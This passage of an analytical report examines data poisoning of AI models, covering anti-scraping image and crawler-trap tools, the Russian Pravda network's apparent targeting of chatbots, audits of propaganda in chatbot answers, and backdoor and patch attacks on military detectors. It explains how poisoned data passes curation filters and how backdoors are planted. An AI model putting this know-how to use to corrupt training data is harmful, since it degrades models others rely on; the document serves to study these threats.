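Artists also can't withdraw a picture once someone has downloaded it. Pleimling and colleagues note that people have only one chance to protect an image. The Chicago group changed Glaze 2.1 to resist a new attack and later released version 2.2, according to the University of Chicago's *Glaze and Nightshade*. These updates don't protect pictures that a developer already has.

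### The argument from cost

When Nightshade launched, more than a year before LightShed, its developers said they wanted to make training on unlicensed pictures more expensive, so that licensing would become a realistic alternative. Their statement, reprinted in *New Nightshade Tool Makes Art into ‘Poison’ for Generative AI Image Engines*, describes this as putting "a small incremental price" on each item that an AI developer takes without permission. They never promised permanent protection. Shawn Shan, the lead developer, later told Cheddar that such tools were "far from future-proof", but compared them to firewalls, which people still use although attackers can get around them.

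This is a reasonable defence of the tool, but it is weaker if filtering costs much less than licensing, because a developer would then have little reason to pay artists. LightShed's makers share their code only on request and for research, so a company would have to build its own version and run it on every picture it collects. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what that would cost for a billion pictures, or compared it with the price of licences.

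The outcome for the artist also depends on what a developer does with the poisoned pictures it detects. If the developer discards them, Nightshade has kept them out of training as the artist wanted, but if it removes the perturbation and trains on the cleaned pictures, the artist has gained only a small delay.

### Downloads and evidence of an effect

Many artists have downloaded the tools. Shan and colleagues report 250,000 downloads of Nightshade in its first five days. Zhao counted five million downloads of Glaze in 21 months, and later almost seven million. The LightShed researchers' page gives a combined total of over 8.8 million downloads for the two tools in 2025. Subtracting Zhao's later figure leaves roughly two million for Nightshade, although the counts may come from different dates.

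Downloads are a poor measure of how many poisoned pictures are online. One person may download several versions and never use them, while another may treat hundreds of pictures. No one appears to have counted the Nightshade pictures on the web or in any large dataset. LightShed could make a count possible, since it rarely mistakes clean pictures for treated ones.

No published evidence shows that Nightshade has changed a commercial model. The successful attacks were all experiments in which researchers controlled the training data. A company that found such damage might not disclose it, and outsiders would have trouble telling it apart from an image generator's ordinary mistakes. A simpler possible explanation is that too few artists have poisoned any one concept to affect a model.

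*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities that support, oppose or discuss AI. It found 465 mentions of Nightshade and 446 of Glaze in posts about practical action against AI. In communities that favour AI or include both sides, 14 posts described a tool or code for removing the protection, or a training test in which the protection had failed. These posts are anecdotal evidence that some users have tried to get around the tools, but they do not show what happened in any company's training run.

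### Traps for web crawlers

Website owners can plant material more directly because they control what their servers send to a crawler. Some of their tools only waste the crawler's time, while others are meant to harm the model trained on what it collects.

Nepenthes, released in January 2025, is a tarpit. When a crawler requests a page, Nepenthes returns generated text with links to more pages of the same kind. The crawler can follow these links indefinitely, using up time and bandwidth. Iocaine works similarly. Pages from either tool may end up in a training set, but much of a tarpit's purpose is to waste the crawler's visit.

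Cloudflare, which handles and protects traffic for many websites, introduced its own maze in March 2025. Its documentation page *AI Labyrinth*, updated in August 2026, explains that the system adds invisible links to catch AI crawlers that disobey a site's instructions. Customers who don't pay can use it too. The Decoder's *Cloudflare unveils AI maze to trap unwanted web crawlers* quotes the company as saying that it doesn't simply block these crawlers because blocking alerts their operators, who then change their methods.

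According to *Scraping the Web?*, AI Labyrinth's pages contain true statements about science that are unrelated to the site being crawled. A model trained on them would learn little of use, but it wouldn't learn anything false. AI Labyrinth is therefore not a poisoning tool, although people often mention it alongside such tools.

Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, aims to harm AI models by supplying text and computer code that read normally but contain deliberate errors. The project asks site owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to this material, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Futurism repeats a claim, made by a source to the technology news site The Register, that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

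Site owners can choose which crawlers to expose to poisoned pages. Most sites have a file called robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should avoid, but a crawler can ignore it. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for forum software, puts its poisoned pages on this list by default, so the poison reaches only crawlers that ignore the list.

### How much of the output reaches training data

Zhang and colleagues traced the output of Nepenthes, Iocaine and Poison Fountain into public datasets. They searched Common Crawl for material from three web locations disclosed on Reddit and found 564 distinct documents. They also found one Nepenthes page from early 2025 in FineWeb, a large public dataset for training language models. That page is direct evidence that planted junk can pass from a live website into a finished training set, a step that Graf and colleagues had only simulated for comments.

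The researchers also tested whether the output could survive public curation methods:

| Material | Share that survived |
|---|---|
| Tarpit text as generated | 16.4% |
| Tarpit text with a full stop after each paragraph | 91.9% |
| Poison Fountain code | 93.6% |
| Ordinary code from GitHub | 95.0% |

The large effect of a full stop shows how crude some of these filters are. One common rule discards lines that don't end in punctuation, so adding a full stop to each line of junk gets it past this rule. The makers of a tarpit could do this with a trivial change to their program.

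Poison Fountain's code passed the filters almost as often as ordinary code because the filters check properties such as format, licence and duplication, not whether a program works. The researchers found invented facts, misused software functions or faulty logic in 66.5% of the samples. The remaining third had none of these defects, so those samples might do no harm in a training set.

The 564 documents found so far outnumber the 250 in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, but tarpit pages and Poison Fountain's varied errors have no common trigger. They are closer to an attempt to degrade models generally, and a few hundred documents among billions are unlikely to have a measurable effect.

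The count is a minimum, since the researchers searched for only three locations and other site owners may run the same tools without announcing it. But there is little sign of heavy use on Reddit. Of the 3,312 posts that described a practical action against AI, only 4.6% involved data poisoning, not counting image tools such as Nightshade. The researchers also examined 465 threads about nine tools, including Glaze and software that detects AI writing, and 57 contained a claim that someone had used one. In communities opposed to AI, nearly half of the threads announcing new tools included doubts about the tools.

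Blocking is much more common than poisoning. According to a figure cited by Zhang and colleagues, more than one million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. A blocked crawler collects nothing from the site, so an owner who blocks it can't feed it poisoned data.

Companies that train commercial models often run their own crawlers, and their datasets are private. They may have collected more of this material than Common Crawl did, or recognised the traps and avoided them. No one seems to have published a measurement of any effect of Nepenthes, AI Labyrinth or Poison Fountain on a commercial model.

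## State-run content campaigns and military use of web-trained models

Governments have more money and wider aims than artists and website owners. Since 2024, researchers have tracked a Russian operation that publishes millions of articles, some of which AI systems repeat.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that copy posts in bulk from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official sites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed it in February 2024 and linked it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages. CheckFirst's previous dataset had about 7 million, though some of the increase may come from better collection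 rather than new articles.

These sites have few readers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one English-language site averages 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network was probably producing content for AI models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

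The direct evidence of such a purpose comes from other Russian operators. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions. The files include plans to influence both people and chatbots through Wikipedia-style sites, media outlets and fake think tanks. Neither Dougan nor the agency speaks for TigerWeb, so the Pravda network's purpose is still only a plausible inference.

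### Learned in training or fetched by search

A false claim can get into a chatbot's answer because the developer trained the model on it or because the chatbot found it in a web search while answering. Only the first is data poisoning in the strict sense, because only training changes what the model has learned. A developer can block a site to stop a chatbot from retrieving it, but the model keeps what it learned in training, even when it runs offline.

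Reports often don't distinguish between material a chatbot learned in training and material it found through a web search, and an answer alone may not show which it was. A working link to an article is good evidence of a search. A claim about an event after the model's training ended must have come from a search or from the user. If a model without web access completes a long, distinctive passage word for word, it almost certainly learned the passage in training. An unsourced false claim from a chatbot with web access could have come from either training or a search.

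### Why the audits disagree

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, did the best-known audit in March 2025. Its analysts tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. They raised each claim in three ways: in a neutral question, in a question that assumed the claim was true, and in a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of 450 responses, debunked them in 48.22%, and gave no clear answer in the rest.

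*LLMs grooming or data voids?* describes a test of four chatbots run from Manchester and Bern the following month. It used 13 prompts, five from NewsGuard, and only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. The study criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using some prompts designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they had flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's scoring rules did count a claim as repeated if the chatbot gave it "only with a caveat urging caution".

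The two studies' results are much closer on how often chatbots linked to Pravda sites. NewsGuard found such links in 56 of 450 answers, or 12%, and the later study found them in 34 of 416, or 8%. Much of the difference in their repetition rates therefore probably comes from prompt wording and scoring.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* attributes the Pravda links to data voids, topics with so little reliable coverage that a search finds mostly poor sources. All 34 answers with Pravda links came from the ten narrowly worded prompts, and none from the three about widely debunked claims. This is good evidence about when a search finds Pravda articles, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. The study acknowledges that a propagandist could create a data void by inventing an event and publishing the only articles about it.

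Four audits from 2026 used newer systems or many more questions. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports a test of Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims that NPR ran with NewsGuard. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) covers a study in which the British think tank Demos examined claims from a fake Russian human rights organisation. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI chose topics without mainstream coverage. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), Greene and Shapiro used software to write questions from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

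| Audit | Systems | Questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | 10 chatbots | 15 false claims, each asked three ways | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025 | 4 chatbots | 13 prompts | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, 2026 | 6 chatbots | 15 false claims, each asked two ways | 180 | about 75% debunked the claim |
| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien, 2026 | 5 models | 50 claims, in three languages | 3,000 | 16.6% served the operation's aims, 52% rejected the claim |
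| GDI, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large | Topics in data voids | 256 | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 5 models | 6,000 questions | nearly 90,000 | under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

The total for the Demos study comes from *AI Manipulation*, a page by Miller, one of the study's researchers. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired OpenAI model that was available only to developers and not in ChatGPT.

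GDI's 70% and Greene and Shapiro's 10% are compatible because they measure different things. GDI measured what happens when hardly any reliable source exists, and it counted answers that repeated a claim even if they attributed or disputed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about a fifth of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48%, or about a third of all its answers. Greene and Shapiro's figure is a better guide to ordinary use, and the rate was lower still for questions that didn't come from propaganda themes.

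These audits mainly provide evidence about chatbots' use of web search. The claims in NPR's audit first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so the chatbots probably found most of them through search. One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a capture the Russian Defence Ministry had announced in July 2026. In eight answers, Mistral sometimes stated the capture as fact and at least once found no evidence for it. A model that had only learned the claim in training would have no ministry statement from that July to quote.

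GDI also tried removing 191 sites from Claude's search results. Those sites appeared in the results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for one with it. But Claude agreed with the claims about as often either way, in 10 and 13 of the 34 answers. The sample is too small to show a difference, but copying could explain the result, because a claim reposted on many sites remains available after a developer blocks some of them.

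The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based research organisation, found that almost a fifth of the answers from four chatbots cited sources attributed to the Russian state. ISD added that limited access to data made it impossible to tell whether grooming was happening on a large scale.

### State material in training data

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl's archive for evidence of training. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found that the archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 one year later. The site helps crawlers by publishing a sitemap, a full list of its pages. Forty thousand pages are only 0.002% of the roughly 2 billion items in one monthly release, before any filtering.

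The researchers then gave the opening sentences of known articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model that had not gone through post-training, and checked whether it continued them correctly. It reproduced a 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model also recalled a press release from China's state broadcaster. The researchers couldn't test it on most Pravda articles because those appeared after its training data ended in December 2023.

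Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, but the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. Articles from Glassbridge, a group of pro-China websites, never reached the archive because the sites load their text with scripts that Common Crawl doesn't run. Graf and colleagues found the same obstacle for advertisements.

Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* reports nearly 2 million documents from Pravda-related domains in Common Crawl for 2024, and about 22,000 in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a curated training dataset from Nvidia. These counts may include ordinary newspapers, because a third of the documents were in Slovak and another third in Ukrainian, and both Slovakia and Ukraine have ordinary news outlets called Pravda. Brandizzi classified only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda. If the counts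 do include real newspapers, that would also explain why more of the documents were in the high-quality part of Nemotron than in the low-quality part.

The best evidence that state material changes models through training concerns China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared CulturaX, an open training dataset, with newspaper articles scripted by the Chinese government and articles from an official study app. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, shared long passages with the state material. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked official domains would miss most of them.

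In a controlled experiment, the researchers also took Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, and trained copies further on government-scripted news, other state-controlled news about the same subjects, or random Chinese web pages. When asked about China's government in Chinese, a copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. The other two sets of documents had weaker effects. The shift persisted after ordinary post-training in English, unlike most of the company preferences in Graf and colleagues' experiments. It may have lasted because the model had seen so little other Chinese text to offset the new articles.

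Nine people compared commercial models' answers to Chinese and English prompts without knowing which language the original prompt was in. They rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons, according to a companion page by Waight and colleagues. This fits the same explanation, but Chinese writing produced without state involvement may also be more favourable to China. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, and they believe the influence so far has been unintentional.

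Researchers have shown that Chinese state media, which the government writes mainly for people, affects models trained on it, but no published study has shown the same for the Pravda network, whose operators probably do write for models.

### Comparison with a controlled experiment

Souly and colleagues could measure the effect of poisoned data by training one model with it and another without it. Auditors of a commercial chatbot have no unpoisoned version to compare it with, and they don't know what the developer trained on or filtered out. Because the Pravda network copies its articles from other sources, a claim the chatbot repeats could have come from RT or Telegram instead. Companies also change their models and search tools, so those changes, rather than the propaganda, may explain a different result a year later.

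The campaigns show what laboratory experiments can't, that a real adversary has kept publishing for years despite exposure and sanctions. The American Sunlight Project estimated the rate at over 20,000 articles every 48 hours. Developers have responded. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a multilingual language model, describes removing the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from the training data.

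### Where armed forces depend on the web

Armed forces also use models trained on web data, so they share this problem with civilian users. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which train their models partly on public web text. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a site that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, beginning with a government version of Google's Gemini.

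A model on a closed classified network can't retrieve a Pravda article through search unless someone imports it, but it retains whatever it learned from the web in training. An analyst who follows the news with a connected chatbot is exposed to what the model finds by searching as well as what it learned in training. Such an analyst might ask something like GDI's question about Volnoye, and a wrong answer would place the village on the wrong side of the front line.

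Military pictures are scarce and often secret, so engineers building image recognition systems may start with a model trained on public photographs from the web and fine-tune it on a smaller military collection. *AutoDetect* identifies the widespread use of open datasets and pretrained models as a source of poisoning risk. An attacker who poisoned a public image collection might affect a military detector without staging anything for a sensor. However, armed forces seldom disclose which pretrained models their systems use, and there is no publicly known case of such an attack.

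### The INSS and Breaking Defense assessments

Two publications from 2026 argue that data poisoning is already a practical threat to national security. In a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Hershkovitz writes that it is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and could affect intelligence assessments, targeting and reconnaissance. The memorandum lists four prominent "real-world" cases, none of them military. One is a 2018 study on predicting doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. Another is Carlini and colleagues' work on Wikipedia and LAION, in which they made no malicious edits and served no poisoned images. In a third case, users did change the behavior of a public system, Microsoft's 2016 chatbot Tay, but they did it by talking to the chatbot.

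Hershkovitz is more careful about the remaining case, the Pravda network, writing that its material "may" later enter training data or appear through search. The memorandum also says the network placed manipulated content in Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles with links to Pravda sites, but the links alone don't show whether a propagandist or a careless editor added them.

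Hershkovitz's warning that people and AI systems may rely on the same corrupted sources is better supported. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) identified 919 websites that had linked to Pravda articles within a year. It reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites, and 81% of those pages, including some from major news outlets, treated the Pravda article as credible. An analyst who checked a chatbot's answer against such a page might mistake the page for independent confirmation.

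Mark Ginsberg makes a stronger claim in *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, a July 2026 commentary in Breaking Defense. He writes that adversaries "are poisoning" the models that defence analysts rely on, but also that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems. He lists Pravda, Glassbridge and RT material in Common Crawl, then says a model reproduced "this content" nearly verbatim. DFRLab got that result with the RT article and with press releases, not with Pravda articles.

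Ginsberg also says the UK AI Security Institute found evidence of adversarial content in the data behind widely used models. But in the institute's study, by Souly and colleagues, the researchers planted the documents themselves, and making a model produce gibberish, as they did, is very different from making it favour a country's account of a war. Ginsberg's claim that only a full retrain can fix a poisoned model is also too strong, since further training on clean data weakened several of the study's backdoors.

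Ginsberg's better-supported point is that censorship in Iran, reporting restrictions in Israel and the Gulf states, and US pressure on satellite companies to withhold images all affect what models can learn about the region, even without a secret attack. Waight and colleagues' results for China make this plausible for text. Nobody appears to have tested whether withholding satellite images has a similar effect on models that interpret them.

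## Which findings about attacker cost carry over to military collection

In 2022, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of a large web dataset for $60 a year. A published list showed what people would download, and request logs showed when they did. A state that stages scenes for enemy sensors also controls the content, but it has to build the scenes physically, and it has no comparable list of what the enemy will collect or log of when the enemy collects it.

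### What a decoy costs

The best public figures on decoy prices come from Ukraine. Metinvest, a Ukrainian steel and mining group, announced in August 2023 that it had built more than 250 decoy weapons, according to Euromaidan Press' *Masters of illusion* (2024). Each one costs between a few hundred and a few thousand euros, according to The Irish Times' *Ukraine decoy weapons exert fake military might and trigger Russian arms wastage* (2023). The workers, who found the specifications on Google, need four days to build a copy of a D-20 howitzer and 14 days for an American M777. A copy of a Sentinel radar can take three weeks, and a 35D6M radar a month.

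Metinvest says its decoy M777 costs under $1,000, with old sewer pipes among the materials. Plywood is cheap but gives off the wrong heat signature, so the builders add metal. A decoy vehicle that can drive costs more, at $10,000 to $25,000 according to Ukrainian military spokesman Yurii Ihnat in Ukrinform's *Iskander missile costs up to $4M*.

These prices come from a manufacturer and a spokesman who both want to show that decoys are cheap compared with the missiles that destroy them. The prices also seem to leave out the cost of the soldiers who guard and move the decoys. Even so, any state with an army can afford decoys. Poisoning web data is still far cheaper per item. For about the price of one decoy M777, Carlini and colleagues could have bought domains hosting 10,000 pictures with the captions they wanted.

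Cheap decoys may also work only for their original purpose. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, written by two US Army officers, describes Ukraine's fake Patriot air defence systems as "medium fidelity". They look real in low-resolution video from cheap drones, which is often all the Russians have, because jamming and air defences keep better cameras away. An analyst who labels training images has more time and may have sharper pictures or radar images of the same site. A decoy that could pass that inspection would cost more, but nobody seems to have published a price for one.

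### A hundred pictures of one decoy

For poisoning, the cost per distinct scene matters more than the cost per picture, because a model learns little from another picture of the same object in the same field. Suppose an army spends $25,000 on a decoy vehicle and $500 to place it in a field. If a satellite photographs the vehicle 100 times, the army has paid $255 per picture, but all 100 show the same paint, the same hedge and similar shadows. A model trained on them might learn to recognise the field instead of the vehicle, and a developer might remove most of them as near-duplicates.

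Now suppose the crew moves the decoy between 20 sites, at $500 a move, and the satellite photographs it five times at each. The army again has 100 pictures, at $350 each, but they show 20 scenes:

cost per scene = (price of decoy ÷ number of sites) + cost per move

= $25,000 ÷ 20 + $500 = $1,750

The single field cost $25,500 per scene. With a $1,000 decoy howitzer instead of the vehicle, each of the 20 scenes would cost $550, of which $500 is for transport. The published price of a decoy is therefore a poor guide to the cost of staging many scenes with it, which depends on the cost of each move. The $500 per move is only an assumption.

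Survey statisticians have a formula for discounting repeated observations, which gives a rough idea of how much the repetition matters:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of pictures, m is the number taken at each site, and r is how alike the pictures from one site are, on a scale from 0 to 1. If r is 0.9, the 100 pictures from one field count as about 1.1 independent pictures, and the 100 pictures from 20 sites count as about 22. The formula was designed for estimating averages, so it doesn't predict how a neural network will train. Even 22 is probably too high, because every site has the same vehicle in it.

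Repeating a known picture in the training data can be enough to change a model's answer for that picture, as Carlini and colleagues did. But a military deceiver would normally want the enemy's model to misidentify other vehicles in other places, which takes varied pictures.

### Guessing what an enemy will photograph

Intelligence agencies keep their lists of targets secret, so a deceiver has to infer them. India did so before its nuclear tests of May 1998, with some unintended American help. Clark (2021), in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*, writes that US analysts noticed preparations for an earlier test at the Pokhran desert site in 1995. When the American ambassador asked India to stop, Indian officials asked why Washington suspected a test, and the ambassador showed them satellite pictures. The officials learned from the pictures which movements of vehicles and equipment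 had given them away. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, a report for Congress, says only that the American protest may have revealed something about American capabilities.

Clark writes that in 1998 crews at Pokhran worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its old parking places by dawn. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and plants. Visiting scientists wore military fatigues so they would look like maintenance troops in satellite pictures.

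India also staged a decoy at the Chandipur missile range, more than a thousand miles from Pokhran. Staff there prepared to test a small air defence missile but brought in extra equipment to make it look like a test of the Agni ballistic missile. Clark cites press reports that American satellites then concentrated on Chandipur and barely covered Pokhran.

If those reports are right, a deceiver can attract collection to a place it chooses, which an attacker cannot do with an already published URL list. But India needed to influence where satellites looked for only a few days, and it had no reason to care which pictures an engineer might later select for a training set.

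### Timing activity around satellites

Outsiders could predict to within about an hour when Wikipedia's snapshot program would copy an article, and they could predict the passes of reconnaissance satellites in 1998 much more precisely. A week after India's nuclear tests that year, Thomson (1998) used orbital data from public websites to calculate when Pokhran had been in view of five American reconnaissance satellites (*India evaded sypsats?*). Three of them took optical and infrared pictures, and two used radar. Amateurs had been tracking such satellites for decades with little more than stopwatches and binoculars.

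The five satellites made a dozen or more passes a day, but the passes were bunched together, usually leaving two gaps a day of three to seven hours. India set off its bombs in one of these gaps, 1.75 hours after one satellite passed and 2.5 hours before the next.

The timing alone is weak evidence of careful planning. The long gaps in Thomson's table add up to 10 to 13 hours a day, so a test at a random moment would have had nearly an even chance of falling in one. The table also shows when a satellite could have seen the site, not when one took a picture. According to Best, American agencies watched Pokhran regularly but not constantly.

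The failure to examine satellite pictures may have helped India as much as the gaps did. David Jeremiah, the retired admiral who reviewed the failure to detect India's preparations, said that "an awful lot of stuff" was set aside before anyone had seen it. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, concludes that the pictures could have given early warning if analysts had studied them in time. In *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998), John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists also complains that analysts "don't always look at every picture".

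Armed forces routinely use satellite timetables. *Space Event Processing*, a chapter on US military space operations, describes the Satellite Reconnaissance Advance Notice programme, through which US Space Command warns American forces about reconnaissance from orbit.

India used timing to avoid being seen, but someone poisoning a training set wants the planted data to be collected. A deceiver who sets up a dummy tank also wants it to be photographed, and precise timing matters less than it did for the Wikipedia attack because the tank can stay in its field for weeks until a satellite passes. The deceiver needs the satellite timetable mainly to hide the preparations, such as the lorry delivering the tank.

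Larger constellations make that work harder to hide. Thirteen evenly spaced passes a day would leave gaps of under two hours, and 100 would leave gaps of about 14 minutes. Some of this coverage is too coarse for recognising equipment. Planet, an American company, photographs most of the world's land about once a day, but at roughly three metres per pixel, so a tank is only two or three pixels long. Drones can take much sharper pictures and don't follow a public timetable.

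More frequent coverage also gives the deceiver more chances to have a staged scene photographed. But it produces more pictures of genuine equipment too, and possibly one of four soldiers carrying a decoy tank, which would show that the tank is fake.

### The odds of reaching the training set

The multiplication that Graf and colleagues used for web comments also gives the inclusion probability of a staged scene:

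p = P(imaged) × P(kept) × P(selected for training) × P(labelled as hoped)

Each chance assumes that the scene has already passed the earlier stages.

A satellite may pass overhead with its camera pointed elsewhere, or cloud may cover the site. Even if the satellite takes a picture, it may never reach the ground. Pierson recommends that satellites filter images on board to save transmission capacity, and such a filter could discard a staged scene before anyone saw it. If the picture does reach the archive, it doesn't matter much that analysts are too busy to look at it that week, because although an unread picture is useless for warning of a nuclear test, an engineer can still have it labelled for training years later.

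The label is the hardest part for the deceiver to control, because the analyst who writes it may recognise the decoy.

Graf and colleagues could measure their chain because Common Crawl and the filters they used are public. No one outside an enemy's intelligence service can do the same for its archive, and there are no published figures for any of the four chances. The cost of deception varies widely with these chances, as two made-up examples show. If each chance is one half, p is 1/16, and an army that wants 100 scenes in the training set has to stage 1,600. At $1,750 each, they cost $2.8 million, less than the $4 million that Ihnat gives as the top price of one Iskander missile. If each chance is one in ten, p is 1 in 10,000, and the army has to stage a million scenes for $1.75 billion.

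Both calculations treat the staged scenes as independent attempts, but their labels are likely to succeed or fail together. Once an analyst recognises a decoy, every picture of it is suspect, including those already in the archive. If a workshop built 80 decoys to the same design, the analyst may be able to find the other 79. On the web, by contrast, an attacker who fails to get one expired domain loses only the pictures at that domain.

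### A patch attack on a military vehicle detector

Even 100 staged scenes in the right training set might have no effect. The nearest military evidence comes from *AutoDetect*, a paper for which researchers at TNO, a Dutch research institute, ran a poisoning attack. They fine-tuned two pretrained object detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, on 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks that they had collected from public internet sources.

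The researchers poisoned part of the training set by digitally blending a small patterned square into the top-left corner of each chosen picture and changing the labels in that picture to "military truck". They then added the square to every test picture and counted how often the detector wrongly reported a truck. They tried nine sizes of square, and the table gives the lowest and highest results. F1, measured here on clean pictures, is an accuracy score that penalises both missed objects and false alarms. The image counts are upper limits, because the researchers trained on only part of the collection.

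| Detector | Poison rate | Poisoned images, at most | Attack success rate | F1 on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 0 | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 437 | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 582 | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 0 | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 291 | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 437 | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 582 | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7% |

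The attack worked about half the time at best, and only at a poison rate of 40%, which visibly damaged the detector. Its F1 score fell by 18 to 32 percentage points. The success rates probably also overstate the square's effect. In many cases, the detectors mistook objects for trucks just as frequently in clean pictures, so the false labels alone may have caused much of the effect.

The TNO trial and the web experiments differ much less in the number of poisoned items than in the poison rate. TNO's researchers poisoned at most 437 pictures at the 30% rate, while 250 documents planted a backdoor in the web experiments at a rate of 0.00016%. Shan and colleagues needed about 100 Nightshade images to damage one concept. The TNO rates are high partly because the whole collection is so small. The researchers never tried the same number of poisoned pictures in a much larger set, so the trial can't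 show whether the count or the rate matters for a vehicle detector. The results therefore don't establish that an attacker must supply 30% of a real military archive, or that 437 pictures would be enough to poison one.

### When the labels are honest

TNO's attacker changed the labels, which a state staging scenes can't do. If the state paints a square on its tanks, an enemy analyst will still label them as tanks. To plant the same backdoor with correct labels, it could paint the square on its trucks in peacetime, so that the enemy's model learns to associate the square with trucks, and then paint the square on its tanks in wartime.

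Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023), in *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, tested an attack of this kind on satellite pictures of Shanghai. They trained a model to tell whether a picture contained a building. In the training set of 3,650 pictures, they digitally added patches only to pictures without buildings and left every label unchanged. In the test pictures, they put the patches on top of buildings, hoping the model would report no buildings.

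Lanier and colleagues call the attack "very weak". They tried two kinds of patch at poison rates of 1%, 10%, 15% and 30%, or roughly 37 to 1,095 pictures. At best, the attack lowered the model's accuracy on patched buildings by 11% from its normal level. That drop may have been chance, because it came at the lowest rate and the same kind of patch did less damage at every higher rate. One of the other patches slightly improved the model.

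The researchers suggest several possible reasons, two of which would also apply to painted trucks. The model could already recognise empty land without the patch, so learning what the patch meant would have done little to improve its accuracy. A truck is just as recognisable without a painted square. The researchers also found that even small differences between patches could stop the model from learning the association. They added their patches by computer, whereas a painted square fades, gets muddy and looks different from different angles.

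Physical triggers can work in other settings. Lanier and colleagues cite earlier research that used real objects as backdoor triggers for face recognition, with high success when the researchers chose the arrangement carefully. But a face fills much of the picture, and a person labelling the pictures might notice the object.

There is little other research on overhead images. geoLab's *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)*, a page about a project that began at the American university William & Mary in 2019, describes the vulnerability of models trained on such images as relatively unknown. No one appears to have published a test in which researchers placed real objects on the ground, photographed them from the air and trained a model on the photographs.

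### Patches on a real vehicle

In the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) attached printed patches to a Jeep to try to hide it from three detection models that had already been trained. They filmed the Jeep from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet and gave themselves full knowledge of the models.

When the researchers added the patches to the pictures by computer, detection fell almost to zero. The printed patches interfered with detection only at low altitude. Above about 100 feet, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The researchers estimate that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at the distances military sensors operate from. The hiding side also can't choose the angle or distance from which the enemy films.

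This was a test of evasion, but the limit on size applies to poisoning too, because a model can't learn a trigger that the sensor doesn't record. The limit is less of a problem for a decoy, which is as big as the vehicle it imitates. The RAND researchers left decoys for later work.

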